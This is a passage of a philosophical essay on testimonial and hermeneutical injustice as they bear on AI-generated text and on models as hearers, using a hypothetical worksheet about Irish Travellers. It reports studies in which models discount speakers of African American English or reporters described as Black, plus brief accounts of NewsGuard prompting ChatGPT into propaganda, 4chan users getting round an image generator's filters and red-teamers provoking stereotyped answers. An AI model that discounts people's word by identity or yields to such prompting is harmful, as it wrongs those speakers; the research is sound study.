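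Fricker thinks that a prejudiced hearer treats the speaker as a source of information but not as an informant. For example, a teacher might notice from a girl's accent that she is a Traveller but ignore what she says. The teacher has then learned from the girl only by observing her, as people learn from footprints.

### Can too much belief be unjust?

In Dyck's version of the scene, Freddie Miles voices the suspicion, and Greenleaf believes him at once because he is a man. Fricker once thought that giving someone too much or too little credibility for such a reason was an injustice, but later decided that giving too much is not. Her reason is that fair distribution matters for scarce goods, like healthcare, and Greenleaf can believe Miles without having less belief to give Marge.

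José Medina replies that people judge credibility by comparison, so when some speakers get too much, others get too little. David Coady thinks credibility is often scarce, because nobody can fully believe everyone. Emmalon Davis argues that too much credibility can even wrong the person who receives it, as when people make a member of a minority speak for the whole group. The one Traveller girl in the class is wronged in this way if everyone takes her answer as the Traveller view.

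Dyck supports the critics with a simulation. Doctors choose between a familiar treatment, which works half the time, and a new one, which works more often. They share their results, which every doctor reports correctly 85% of the time, but doctors in the dominant group trust one another's reports more than that. Suppose the doctors know that the new treatment works either 60% or 40% of the time, and the true rate is 60%. One reported success with it should multiply a doctor's odds that it is the better treatment by 0.57/0.43, or about 1.33. A doctor who treats the report as certain multiplies them by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

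This overconfidence made the whole community less likely to settle on the better treatment. When the community did settle on it, doctors in the dominant group became confident sooner than the others. Dyck plausibly concludes that the excess was unjust to the others, but the dominant group's head start came with a greater risk of ending up wrong.

### A description hears no one

None of this applies directly to the worksheet, because no Traveller took part in the exchange and so none could be disbelieved. The teacher asked for a paragraph and the assistant wrote it.

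Some researchers use the term more loosely. According to *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025), models commit testimonial injustice when they give lower scores to sentences that mention a particular gender, religion or nationality, or that follow a group's own way of writing. Marking down a group's way of writing resembles disbelief. But many sentences that mention Muslims are written by non-Muslims, so a low score for the mention alone doesn't discredit any Muslim speaker. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) also applies the term to mistranslating speakers of less dominant languages. Being mistranslated can seriously harm these speakers, but it is different from being disbelieved.

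Mollema's general definition of epistemic injustice requires only that someone be wronged as a knower. The worksheet might meet that definition, but this wouldn't be enough to make the wrong testimonial. Fricker's account requires a hearer. That might be a pupil who reads the worksheet and later meets a Traveller, a teacher who weighs a Traveller's word against the assistant's output, or the model when a Traveller tells it something.

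### Readers who later meet a member

Kay and colleagues describe two ways in which generated text can damage a group's credibility. In *amplified* testimonial injustice, a model reproduces and magnifies socially biased views from its training data. In *manipulative* testimonial injustice, people deliberately steer a model into producing falsehoods that discredit someone.

Kay and colleagues' main example of amplified injustice is a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. In January 2023 NewsGuard asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, to write texts based on 100 false narratives, and it did so for 80 of them. It refused, for example, to write that Barack Obama was born in Kenya. Two months later GPT-4 wrote texts for all 100. One prompt asked for propaganda from the viewpoint of the Chinese Communist Party, and ChatGPT described the camps that hold Uyghurs as "vocational education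 and training centers". Kay and colleagues call this a clear instance of state-sponsored testimonial injustice, since eyewitnesses have described mass detention and forced labour.

They also acknowledge that the NewsGuard study simulated misinformation and was not an authentic case of epistemic injustice. It is also a strange example of amplification, because NewsGuard deliberately prompted for the propaganda it received, and deliberate prompting is supposed to be characteristic of manipulation. A better example would be a pupil who asked a neutral question about Xinjiang and received the Chinese government's position.

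Also, nobody disbelieved a Uyghur when ChatGPT produced the text, and NewsGuard's staff knew it was false. But suppose a student believes the text and then doubts a former detainee who describes a camp. There is now a speaker, a hearer and a credibility deficit. If the student would equally doubt a Norwegian journalist who said the same thing, though, the cause is misinformation, not prejudice against Uyghurs. The case meets Fricker's conditions only if the text has also led the student to distrust Uyghurs as such. It might have, because it presented the centres as a way to deal with terrorism and extremism. So the generated text is better described as false information that may cause testimonial injustice than as an instance of it.

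ChatGPT also repeated the claim that parents of the children killed in the 2018 Parkland school shooting were hired actors. This attacks the parents' credibility directly. But Kay and colleagues say that conspiracy theorists targeted them for supporting gun control, which is a political position and not obviously a social identity in Fricker's sense.

As examples of manipulation, they describe racist images that users of the forum 4chan made by getting round the filters of Microsoft's image generator, and a candidate for Congress in Missouri who asserted that the video of George Floyd's murder was a deepfake. The candidate's claim is their clearest example of an attack on real evidence. No model had to generate anything for it, because people already knew such fakes were possible.

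The worksheet is much milder than any of this, but it could also prepare pupils to doubt someone. Pupils who have learned that Travellers cause their own troubles already have a reason to discount a Traveller who talks about discrimination. Medical notes written by people can have a similar effect. Medical Economics' *Study* covers research in which most kinds of wording that undermine a patient's credibility appeared more often in notes about Black patients than in notes about others. The next doctor may read such a note before meeting the patient. Unlike the assistant, a clinician who writes such a note has usually heard the patient speak and may already have wronged them. Counting phrases also doesn't show how much less the next doctor believes the patient.

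If such doubts take hold, they can become self-confirming. *Self-fulfilling testimonial injustice* (de Bruin, 2025) uses research on labour-market discrimination to explain how credibility deficits entrench themselves and wear away people's trust in their own judgement. A Traveller girl whom nobody in class believes may stop speaking up, get less practice at arguing her case, and so become less reliable. Her classmates' low opinion of her reliability would then be accurate, and a researcher who compared only her current credibility with her current reliability would find no credibility deficit.

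### People who believe the machine instead

Kay and colleagues argue that algorithmic testimonial injustice requires a credibility excess for the algorithm, so that people believe it over the person it discredits. Pozzi (2023), in *How much credibility does my testimony deserve?*, describes Kathryn, a woman in acute pain who could not get medication because of an algorithm's score.

Fricker's point that belief isn't scarce doesn't help when two claims contradict each other, because their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. If a pupil is 80% sure that the worksheet's explanation is right, the pupil can be at most 20% sure of a Traveller's incompatible one. But often the claims don't contradict each other. A girl who says that her family never kept horses doesn't contradict the generic claim that Travellers love horses, since generics allow exceptions, and her classmates can believe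 her without changing their view of Travellers.

Hummel objects that clinicians may discount a patient's word because of automation bias, the tendency to defer to decision-support software. If they would trust the score over any patient, they may be making a bad mistake, but it isn't clearly an epistemic injustice. Deferring can also be right if the software is more accurate. The mother in Cork is a far better source than any assistant on whether her local pub turns her away, though an assistant with census figures may be more accurate about how many Travellers live in houses.

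Recent experiments don't support the idea that people simply trust machines more:

- In an experiment with 1,502 American adults, described in PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI*, participants read fictional conversations about health. They trusted advice from a human nurse more than advice from an AI, though how intuitive the advice was mattered most.
- Readers in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) trusted comments less when the label said that an AI had written them than when it said that a person had done so with AI help.
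- *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports the opposite preference, but neither kind of advice changed what people did when there were incentives at stake.
- Researchers writing in Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT change your mind?* found that ChatGPT could shift even strongly held beliefs, but saw little evidence that this was because people knew the source was an AI.

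None of these experiments set an AI's description of a group against the word of a member of that group. The closest evidence comes from *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), in which people targeted by stereotypes tried to make models produce discriminatory answers. They found the answers hard to dismiss because the AI seemed to be summing up what most people think. One felt "overpowered by logic", and some briefly wondered whether the claims were true. Some members of the groups described therefore gave the AI too much credibility and doubted their own word. These findings come from interviews with people who had set out to provoke such answers, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

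A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give the worksheet to some classes and not to others, then send each class a visitor who says that discrimination explains most of Travellers' difficulties. They would introduce the visitor as a Traveller in half the classes and as a settled person in the other half. These results are invented:

| | Believe settled visitor | Believe Traveller visitor | Gap |
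|---|---|---|---|
| No worksheet | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Worksheet, possible result A | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Worksheet, possible result B | 75% | 45% | 30 points |

In result A, pupils defer to the worksheet and so doubt anyone who contradicts it. In result B, the worksheet widens the gap between the two visitors by 20 points, which would be evidence that it encourages testimonial injustice. Even if pupils believed both visitors equally, that might be unfair to the Traveller, who probably knows more about the subject. Repeating the test with a worksheet that pupils think a person wrote would show whether attributing it to a machine makes any difference.

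### Models as hearers

People also tell models things. If a Traveller asks an assistant for help with a dispute with her landlord, the advice will depend on how far the model treats her account as true. Whether or not models can assert anything, they clearly give some of the things people tell them more weight than others.

The best-known early evidence concerns dialect. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted a method in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. They gave 12 models, the newest of them GPT-4, remarks in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race. For each adjective x, they compared how likely the model was to apply it to the two speakers:

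log [P(x | remark in African American English) / P(x | remark in standard English)]

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 associated African American English with words such as "lazy", although they used only positive words, such as "brilliant", when researchers asked them openly about African Americans. In invented trials where the defendant's remark was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the remark was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. In murder cases, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. Training on human feedback had improved what models said openly about African Americans but had no clear effect on the hidden associations.

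Those models are obsolete, but later ones show the same prejudice. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 later models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. All 19 were less likely to judge the same self-introductions professional when they were written in African American English, by 77 percentage points on average. A defender could say that professional tone is partly a matter of convention, but that wouldn't justify rating the African American English versions less credible, which 14 of the 19 models also did, by 14 points on average. This result rests on only 15 pairs of texts, which Törnberg produced by applying grammatical rules.

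The hiring bias reversed when the test used names instead of dialect. All 19 models rated people with Arab or Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names. Törnberg suspects that developers corrected the bias that auditors most often look for and left the less visible one alone.

The dialect gap can widen when a model compares texts side by side. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets. The gaps were generally larger when a model saw both versions at once, and in DeepSeek-V3 the average effect grew by about 52%. This matters in cases like the landlord's, where a model may read both sides' accounts together. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports that the problem extends beyond American English.

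Other results are less bleak. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), a small test of three models, found that dialect made little difference to the jobs the models assigned speakers or to how likely they rated speakers to get into trouble. The models did infer from African American English that a speaker was working-class and had little formal education. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) measured refusals to answer, which are not the same as disbelief. It found that two open models refused more requests when users said they were Black, but refused almost none when the instructions were in dialect.

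### Reports that count for nothing

A more direct test of belief comes from Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*. A model has to work out which of two urns a chip came from. One contains mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. The model sees one chip, and a simulated reporter announces the colour of another from the same urn. The reporter tells the truth 80% of the time, but the model doesn't know this and has to estimate the reporter's reliability, q. If a share p of the chips in the red urn are red, and the blue urn has the same share of blue ones, a report of "red" should multiply the odds of the red urn by

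[(1 − p) + q(2p − 1)] / [p − q(2p − 1)]

With p = 0.7 and q = 0.8, this is about 1.63. With q = 0.5 it is exactly 1, so the report counts for nothing. The researchers kept the chips and reports the same and changed only the description of the reporter. These are some of the results for reporters described as Black (B) or white (W):

| Model | Reports set aside (q = 0.5), B / W | Average q for the rest, B / W |
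|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high effort | 46% / 9% | 0.85 / 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low effort | 35% / 47% | 0.99 / 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% / 73% | 0.93 / 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 39% / 29% | 0.78 / 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 0% / 0% | 0.91 / 0.86 |

Luna trusted Black reporters slightly more than white ones when it assessed them at all. But it set aside so many of their reports that their overall average was lower:

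- Black reporters: 0.54 × 0.85 + 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.69
- white reporters: 0.91 × 0.81 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.78

In an audit that left out the reports Luna had set aside, Luna would appear to favour Black reporters. But Luna is the extreme case. Terra set aside more reports from white reporters, and the differences for Haiku and Sonnet were not statistically significant.

Arnold and colleagues attribute the racial gap in trust to training against prejudice. A model that has learned not to judge people by race can comply by ignoring the racial label, but it can also comply by declining to judge the person at all, and so disregard their report. Luna often set reports aside on grounds of impartiality. Warning a low-effort version of Luna that reports were sometimes inaccurate raised the share of reports it set aside from 34% to 72% for Black reporters and from 13% to 37% for white reporters. Feedback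 worked much better than warnings. When models played twelve rounds and learned after each one whether the report was true, the gap fell below 0.02 by the last rounds in four of the five configurations tested.

### An injustice without prejudice

Luna's treatment of Black reporters meets most of Fricker's conditions, if a model can count as a hearer and a simulated reporter can stand in for a speaker. Luna gave Black reporters 0.69 when they deserved 0.8, because of how they were described. The missing condition is prejudice in Fricker's sense. Luna showed no sign of emotional investment in doubting them, and models changed their estimates when they were given the evidence, whereas prejudice resists evidence.

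One could drop that condition and require only that the speaker's identity lowers their credibility without good reason. Hummel notes that some philosophers already work without the condition, including Elizabeth Anderson, who writes about epistemic injustice in institutions. For example, a council that accepts complaints only from people with a fixed address would discount the word of nomadic Travellers, even if every clerk liked them.

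This change makes the account fit models as hearers, but it removes the prejudice that made Greenleaf blameworthy. Blame then needs another basis, such as a company's failure to fix a gap that it had measured. The looser condition also makes the argument about credibility excess harder to avoid. Opus 5 gave white reporters 0.86 and Black reporters 0.91, when both deserved 0.8. Fricker would find no deficit in either case, but on a purely comparative view of credibility, the white reporters might have a complaint.

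Even the revised account doesn't cover the worksheet, since no Traveller was speaking to the assistant. The most defensible claim about the worksheet is that it may lead readers to doubt Travellers later. This claim keeps Fricker's concept unchanged, including its requirement of prejudice. The generated text may cause testimonial injustice, but the human hearer commits it. Deference to the machine isn't a distinct form of this injustice. Pupils who would trust the worksheet over anyone who contradicted it show automation bias, while those who would trust it only over a Traveller show ordinary prejudice.

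The teacher could also paste the mother's complaint into the assistant and ask whether she is right. The assistant would then be a hearer, judging her word against what it had learned about Travellers mostly from settled people. If it set her account aside in the name of impartiality, the teacher might well do the same and think it fair. Before selling the assistant to schools, a company could check for this by submitting the same letter twice, presented once as a Traveller parent's and once as a settled parent's.

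## Missing and distorted concepts

The mother who complains about the worksheet knows what she wants to say, but the teacher may not believe her. Other people can't find words for what has happened to them, or the words they find mean something different to the listener. Fricker's account of hermeneutical injustice (from "hermeneutics", the study of interpretation) deals with such failures. It seems to fit generated text better than her account of testimonial injustice does, because hermeneutical injustice can occur without anybody committing it.

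### How "sexual harassment" got its name

Fricker's main example is Carmita Wood, who worked in the physics department at Cornell University in the 1970s. Clanchy (2023), in *Whose Hermeneutical Marginalization?*, retells the story from a memoir by Susan Brownmiller. A distinguished professor kept brushing against Wood's breasts while reaching for papers, and once cornered her in a lift and kissed her. Wood asked for a transfer, the university refused, and she resigned. When she applied for unemployment insurance, an investigator asked why she had left. She could say only that her reasons were "personal", and he turned down her claim.

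Wood then told her story to a women's group that included a colleague, Lin Farley. Several of Farley's students had been through something similar. The group decided to hold a public meeting but had no name for its subject until someone suggested "sexual harassment" and the others agreed at once. Fricker's critics say her account leaves out what women of colour had already done about such treatment at work.

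Clanchy sets out Fricker's account as four conditions. A person suffers a hermeneutical injustice if:

1. They have an interest in making something about themselves intelligible to someone, who may be another person or themselves. Wood needed the investigator to understand why she had left.
2. A gap in the shared stock of concepts stops them from doing so.
3. The gap exists because some group has had too little part in making and spreading concepts. Fricker calls this hermeneutical marginalisation.
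4. They belong to that group.

The third condition separates injustice from bad luck. Someone with a disease that no doctor has identified can't explain what is wrong with them either, but nobody's exclusion caused that gap. In Wood's case, men dominated journalism, politics, law and the universities, where new concepts mostly spread. People try hardest to understand things when understanding them is useful, and these men had nothing to gain from naming what the professor did.

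Wood did have some words, such as "unwanted kissing". Clanchy uses the philosopher Rachel Fraser's account to explain why they weren't enough. On this account, a concept fits a speaker's purpose to the extent that the hearer will draw the conclusions the speaker needs from it, and won't draw conclusions that hurt the speaker. Hearers readily draw a conclusion when it takes them little effort and the people around them accept it as legitimate. The investigator was unlikely to conclude from "the professor made me feel uncomfortable" that Wood had been seriously wronged and deserved the money, but he might well have concluded this from "the professor sexually harassed me".

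Clanchy would drop the fourth condition because of another of Fricker's examples, from Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*. Joe, a white, educated journalist, rings the police to say he is being harassed by a man who follows him, phones at all hours and wants to convert him. The officer asks about injuries, threats, damage and blackmail. Joe answers no to each, and the officer ends the call with a remark about religious freedom. Fricker treats this as a one-off injustice. Clanchy replies that the gap came from the marginalisation of a socially powerless group to which Joe doesn't belong (women are the obvious candidate, since they are stalked more often). If that is right, excluding one group from making concepts can wrong people outside it. For example, a settled man whose wife is a Traveller might struggle to explain to his parents what happens when he and his wife try to book a hotel.

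### Concepts that people have but don't apply

Later philosophers have found cases in which everyone has the concept. *Hermeneutical Injustice* (Falbo, 2022) discusses Chanel Miller, whom Brock Turner, a student athlete at Stanford, sexually assaulted while she was unconscious. Miller understood what had happened to her, and everyone in court knew the word "rapist". But Turner's father wrote to the judge about his son's swimming and schoolwork, and a friend wrote that Turner was "not a monster". The judge sentenced Turner to six months in jail, and he served three. In another case, a judge refused to let prosecutors try a sixteen-year-old as an adult for rape, noting that the boy came from a good family and would probably get into a good college.

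Falbo argues that a second concept, the "golden boy", keeps people from applying the first. They think of rapists as creeps and strangers, so they don't believe a charming athlete could be one. She calls this positive hermeneutical injustice because it comes from having a bad concept, and calls cases like Wood's negative because a good concept is missing. People can know a concept and still misapply it, just as many people who know what fruit is would leave out avocados.

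The friend's letter suggests that its writer accepted much of Miller's story but resisted the word "rapist". The friend acknowledged that rape happens on campuses but wrote that this "isn't always because people are rapists", and blamed drink and clouded judgement. This seems different from testimonial injustice, in which people would simply disbelieve Miller.

Katharine Jenkins argued in 2017 that distorted concepts can also mislead victims about their own experience. Someone who has absorbed the myth that rape always involves a violent stranger may not recognise that their partner raped them, even though the law defines rape clearly enough.

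Distortion can also be flattering. Delgado-Verges (2026), in *From Conceptual Lacuna to Conceptual Distortion*, looks at the neurodiversity movement, which treats conditions such as autism as natural variations in how minds work. Some clinicians have adopted the word "neurodivergence" but still describe a list of deficits. On social media, some people celebrate mental conditions so warmly that those who suffer from them can't describe the suffering in the same terms. Delgado-Verges thinks they may feel guilty both for having the diagnosis and for failing to see the good in it.

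Sometimes a group has developed a good concept that others refuse to use. Gaile Pohlhaus calls this wilful hermeneutical ignorance. Kristie Dotson calls the resulting wrong contributory injustice, because people who insist on a prejudiced concept when a better one is available prevent the group from contributing what it knows. A listener can also distort a speaker's meaning without ill will. In *Interpretive injustice*, Dominik (2025) imagines a religious speaker talking about grace to a secular audience. A listener who sincerely tries to summarise the talk will probably change its content, because the speaker and listener draw different conclusions from the word "grace".

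Suppose a security guard follows an Irish Traveller girl round a shop, and she tells her classmates it was racism. They know the word, but some of them think racism is only about skin colour, and they have all just read in the worksheet that Travellers "find it hard to fit in with modern life". That phrase lets them describe what happened in the shop as a Traveller's difficulty fitting in, leaving out what the guard did. The girl has a concept that Traveller organisations have used for years, but her classmates already have a worse one that seems to explain the same event.

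### What a company adds to a structural injustice

Fricker writes that "no agent perpetrates hermeneutical injustice", because it is purely structural. The investigator was unhelpful to Wood, but he didn't create the gap, and no individual man kept the term out of English. The sceptic who said that text nobody wrote can't wrong anybody therefore can't easily object here, since the gap had no author either. An unemployment form with no suitable box can help keep such a gap open, as can a program that writes worksheets.

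On this account, the wrong occurs only when someone tries, or at least needs, to make something understood and fails. Until something like the incident in the shop happens, the worksheet has only made such a failure more likely. Nobody commits this kind of wrong, so nobody in particular has to put it right, even when it harms someone as it harmed Wood.

The company behind the assistant makes this case different from the one in 1975, when no firm supplied half the country with its descriptions of office life. The company behind the worksheet does something like that for schools, and it can check and change what its assistant writes. *Speak No Evil* argues that particular agents may bear substantial responsibilities even where the injustice is structural, and that Fricker's account allows for this. Medina (2013), in *Imposed Silences and Shared Hermeneutical Responsibilities*, also treats these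 responsibilities as shared. The company is a bit like someone who buys an old building with no ramp. They didn't design it, but they are the ones who can add a ramp, and if they do nothing for a few years, they are partly to blame for the lack of one.

Building an assistant, like journalism and law, also spreads concepts. The people who write the rating guidelines, compare the answers and decide what counts as a high-quality web page influence which words very many readers meet. Very few of these people are likely to be Travellers. If taking part would be of value to Travellers, this meets Fricker's description of hermeneutical marginalisation, even if the output is good.

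Pohlhaus's idea fits companies better than it fits models, because it is hard to say what it would mean for a model to refuse a concept wilfully. If a Traveller organisation writes to a company with examples and better wording, and the company files the letter and releases the next version of its model without acting on it, the company's managers have ignored a concept they were given.

The company is still only partly responsible. If it closed tomorrow, people would still say that Travellers find it hard to fit in, as they did long before AI assistants existed.

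### Smiling warriors and casualty figures

Kay and colleagues apply Fricker's idea to AI in two ways. One is *generative hermeneutical ignorance*, which occurs when a system erases or misportrays a group because it lacks cultural and contextual understanding. Their example is a slideshow made with the image generator Midjourney, which a blogger discussed in March 2023. It showed a time traveller taking group selfies with people from the past. Native Americans and Japanese warriors beamed at the camera like modern Americans, and Spanish conquistadors smiled beside the Aztecs whose empire they destroyed.

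The request for selfies probably explains some of the grinning, since people often grin in selfies. The Aztec picture is harder to excuse, but it isn't a hermeneutical injustice on Fricker's conditions, because no Aztec warrior was trying to make himself understood. Kay and colleagues answer that people need an honest view of history to build good concepts now. That is reasonable, but it makes the picture only a possible cause of later misunderstanding, much like the worksheet.

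*Hermeneutical access injustice* occurs when a system gives people worse or different information because of who they are. For instance, speakers of African American English had trouble with voice-controlled devices unless they changed how they spoke. The main example is a study in which Kazenwadel and Steinert asked GPT-3.5 in several languages how many people had died in particular airstrikes. For a strike on alleged members of the PKK, the Kurdish armed group, the average death toll it gave was lower in Turkish than in Kurmanji, or Northern Kurdish. For Israeli airstrikes, the figures were higher in Arabic than in Hebrew. In one case, the model was more likely to deny that the strike had happened when asked in Hebrew.

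It would be alarming if a current assistant did this. But the Turkish reader lacks a number, and every language has the concept of being killed, so calling this hermeneutical injustice stretches the term a long way. Martin Miragoli's *zetetic* injustice, which Mollema describes, fits better. It wrongs people by obstructing their attempts to find something out. This still leaves out the dead and their families, who perhaps have the stronger complaint, because the low figure makes it easier for the other side to dismiss anyone who mentions them.

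Kay and colleagues trace hermeneutical ignorance to the "inherent limitations of current technology". They write that models lack the embodied and cultural knowledge that people acquire by living. They add that a model's ignorance is built in, unlike the ignorance that people can correct in one another by talking.

They were writing about the systems of 2023, and embodiment was a doubtful explanation even then. A historian of Mexico has never lived among Aztecs but would notice the smiles immediately, because the historian has read the right things and thinks to use them. Today's leading assistants have been trained on much the same books. If someone asks one whether Aztec warriors would have posed happily with conquistadors, it will almost certainly answer no and give the reasons. So it is no longer plausible that such systems lack access to the relevant concepts, at least for groups that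 scholars have written about at length.

Assistants may still fail to apply what they know when nobody asks about it. One that can explain exactly what is wrong with "find it hard to fit in" may still write the phrase into a worksheet. The language of the question also still matters. In the SAFARI tests, two leading models endorsed more stereotypes about Ghanaians in Akan than in English. This suggests that a model may apply what it knows less reliably in one language than in another, though the tests don't show whether casualty figures still vary with the language of the question. Correcting an assistant improves only that conversation, so the remedy through dialogue that Kay and colleagues describe has to involve the company that makes the assistant.

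### Languages with little text

Concepts differ between languages as well as between groups. Swahili, for example, has separate words for rice growing in a field (*mpunga*), uncooked rice (*mchele*) and cooked rice (*wali*). Linguists call the missing English words lexical gaps. A system trained mainly on English could easily use *mpunga* to mean cooked rice.

In *Diversity and Language Technology* (2024), Helm, Bella and colleagues named the general problem "language modeling bias". According to the summary in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, they argue that language technology tends to be precise in the languages of dominant groups and much less able to represent concepts that matter in marginalised communities. They regard this as an epistemic injustice. Fricker's first condition helps to separate the serious cases from the rest. Confusion about rice is a nuisance, but people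 may need a particular word to explain a family obligation to a court or a grief to a doctor. If a system can't handle that word, the gap frustrates their interest in being understood.

*Invisible Languages* estimates how many languages are at risk by comparing their strength in daily life with their presence online. For 7,613 languages, it combines the number of native speakers with a scale of how securely each generation passes the language on. It then measures how much of each language appears in web archives, Wikipedia, and collections of datasets and models. This gives four groups:

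| Group | Strength in daily life | Presence online | Share of languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongholds | high | high | 33% |
| Digital Echoes | low | high | 6% |
| Fading Voices | low | low | 36% |
| Invisible Giants | high | low | 27% |

Javanese has over 69 million speakers but very little presence on the platforms that matter most for training, while Icelandic, with about 320,000 speakers, has a disproportionately large presence. The study finds that many of the roughly 2,000 Invisible Giants are in formerly colonised regions, and argues that colonial governments and later institutions chose which languages to invest in. If so, the gap came from exclusion, which would satisfy Fricker's third condition.

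The study describes the Invisible Giants as languages with millions of speakers, but a language joins the group by scoring above a cut-off, which many much smaller languages could do. Elsewhere the study says that the 2,000 languages have millions of speakers *collectively*, a far weaker claim. It also says that the cut-off is the median, but the published shares put 60% of the languages above it for strength in daily life, and no more than half can be above a median. These problems affect the exact size of the groups but not the contrast between Javanese and Icelandic.

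The study also counts text and doesn't test any model. Scarce text makes poor performance likely but doesn't show which concepts are missing. In one example, isiZulu training data might contain no words for dinosaurs or evolution, which would make it hard to discuss science with a model in isiZulu. Here the speakers can't get at a concept from elsewhere, whereas Helm and colleagues worry that the system can't represent the speakers' own concepts. The study also warns that if a model is bad at a language, people who speak it will write online in another one, which leaves less text for the next model. This is plausible, but the study has no data over time to test it.

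A language can also be scarce online because its speakers want it so, as some Travellers may with Gammon.

### Okra

Mollema thinks that models could gradually destroy concepts. He calls this *generative hermeneutical erasure*. Erasure in the earlier, six-part sense is a matter of comparing a text with a better one, whereas Mollema means that a people stops using its own ways of making sense of life. His argument runs roughly like this:

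- Some concepts work like hinges, an image from Ludwig Wittgenstein. People don't normally question them, and because they stay put, other questions can turn on them.
- Someone who lacks a hinge can't say the things that depend on it. Wood was in this position before anyone had coined "sexual harassment".
- Language models learn mostly from Western text, so concepts that are rare in it seldom turn up in their answers. The answers nonetheless read as if they came from no particular place.
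- As people come to rely on models for learning and advice, they will hear and use the rare concepts less, until the concepts drop out of use.

Mollema's example is the thought of the Akan people of Ghana. In their tradition, *okra* gives life to the body, *sunsum* activates a person, *mogya* is blood as the social side of human nature, and *ntoro* is a spiritual inheritance from the father. In July 2025 he asked ChatGPT what gives life to the body, what drives a person, why human beings are social, and how fatherhood shapes children. The answers mentioned none of the four concepts.

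Mollema accepts that a model can define *okra* for anyone who asks, and says it needn't answer in Akan terms by default. It isn't obvious what is then left to object to, since an Akan doctor might well talk about oxygen if a stranger asked the same question in English.

So no single answer seems to wrong anybody. Mollema objects to the practice as a whole, which he says makes real pluralism between cultures impossible. "Impossible" is too strong, because a user who already knows the word can bring up the concept with one more question. But a teenager in Accra who has never heard of *sunsum* can't ask for it. They are in something like Wood's position, except that the concept exists and the program they are talking to contains it but doesn't use it. This seems to be the best version of the argument, and it doesn't require the program to tell every user in Norway about *okra*.

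The concession also doesn't cover questions that contain clues about the asker's culture. Suppose the teenager writes in Akan, mentions a grandfather's funeral and asks what happens to a person at death. An answer that draws only on biology and Christianity would ignore those clues, and calling it the default would not excuse that. Mollema's four questions contained no such clues, so we can't infer how ChatGPT would have responded to them. Someone could repeat the test in an afternoon, with and without the clues, and count how often the concepts appear.

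Mollema also lacks evidence for the last step, that people will lose their concepts as a result. He cites research by Atari and colleagues in which ChatGPT was given "bread", "lettuce" and "oven" and tended to pair the two foods, as Western people do. People elsewhere more often pair the bread with the oven. This is evidence of the model's habits, but not of whether users pick them up. Akan ideas are also passed on through grandparents, funerals and schools, and those ideas have survived a colonial government that was far more intrusive than a chatbot. Mollema could reply that chatbots are involved in everyday learning, such as homework, in a way that the colonial government was not.

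He considers the objection that cultures share a great deal, since drivers everywhere know what to do when the fuel gauge points to "E". He answers that models repeat shared ideas because they are common, so the ideas that get lost are the rare and distinctive ones. This is a good answer, and it applies more widely than his definition, which covers only non-Western ways of knowing. A rare idea from Irish Travellers would be just as exposed, even though Ireland is a Western country.

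In another of his examples, reporters asked the Chinese model DeepSeek who the dissident artist Ai Weiwei was, and it replied that it couldn't answer. Somebody presumably created that gap on purpose, so it is clear whom to blame. Nobody planned the problem with *okra*, so the complaint has to be that Akan people had no say in what an answer looks like by default, and that the companies that do have a say haven't looked into it.

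### When a model supplies the word

A woman in Wood's situation today could describe the professor's behaviour to an assistant without knowing any term for it. The assistant would almost certainly tell her that this is sexual harassment, and could help her write the appeal. Unlike a dictionary, a model can help someone who doesn't know which word to look up, because it can start from a clumsy description. This could help the autistic woman in one of Delgado-Verges's cases, who has never come across the idea of neurodiversity. She sees herself as defective and tries hard to pass as normal, which research suggests can damage a person's sense of who they are.

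A model would have been less help to Wood herself, since in 1975 there was hardly any text from which it could have learned the term. Kay and colleagues hope that models can also help to articulate experiences that nobody has yet put into words, partly because models don't think quite as people do. Perhaps a model could have come up with "sexual harassment", which combines two ordinary words. But the women in Farley's group recognised their own experience in the phrase, then used it in public until other people did too. A phrase suggested in a private chat lacks that shared recognition and public use.

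There is some direct evidence that models can help. In *Surfacing and Applying Meaning*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) worked with LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan, which legalised same-sex marriage in 2019 but where online hostility is still common. They interviewed ten people about how they coped, then held design workshops with eight, who said they wanted an AI to collaborate with them rather than speak for them. The researchers then built Queerbot, a chatbot that looks up relevant material before it answers and can help a user reflect, find validation, rehearse a discussion or find support from allies. Eleven people tried it, and it helped them reinterpret hostile posts and express their own experience with less of the tiring work of doing so alone.

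The trial had only eleven participants and was too short to show whether anyone's parents understood them better afterwards. Queerbot was also built to pass on knowledge that LGBTQ+ communities had created. Chen and colleagues mention a Reddit forum for bisexual people whose members developed their own terms, jokes and stories. So the trial is evidence that a model can bring a community's concepts to someone who needs them at that moment, but it doesn't show whether a model can create new ones.

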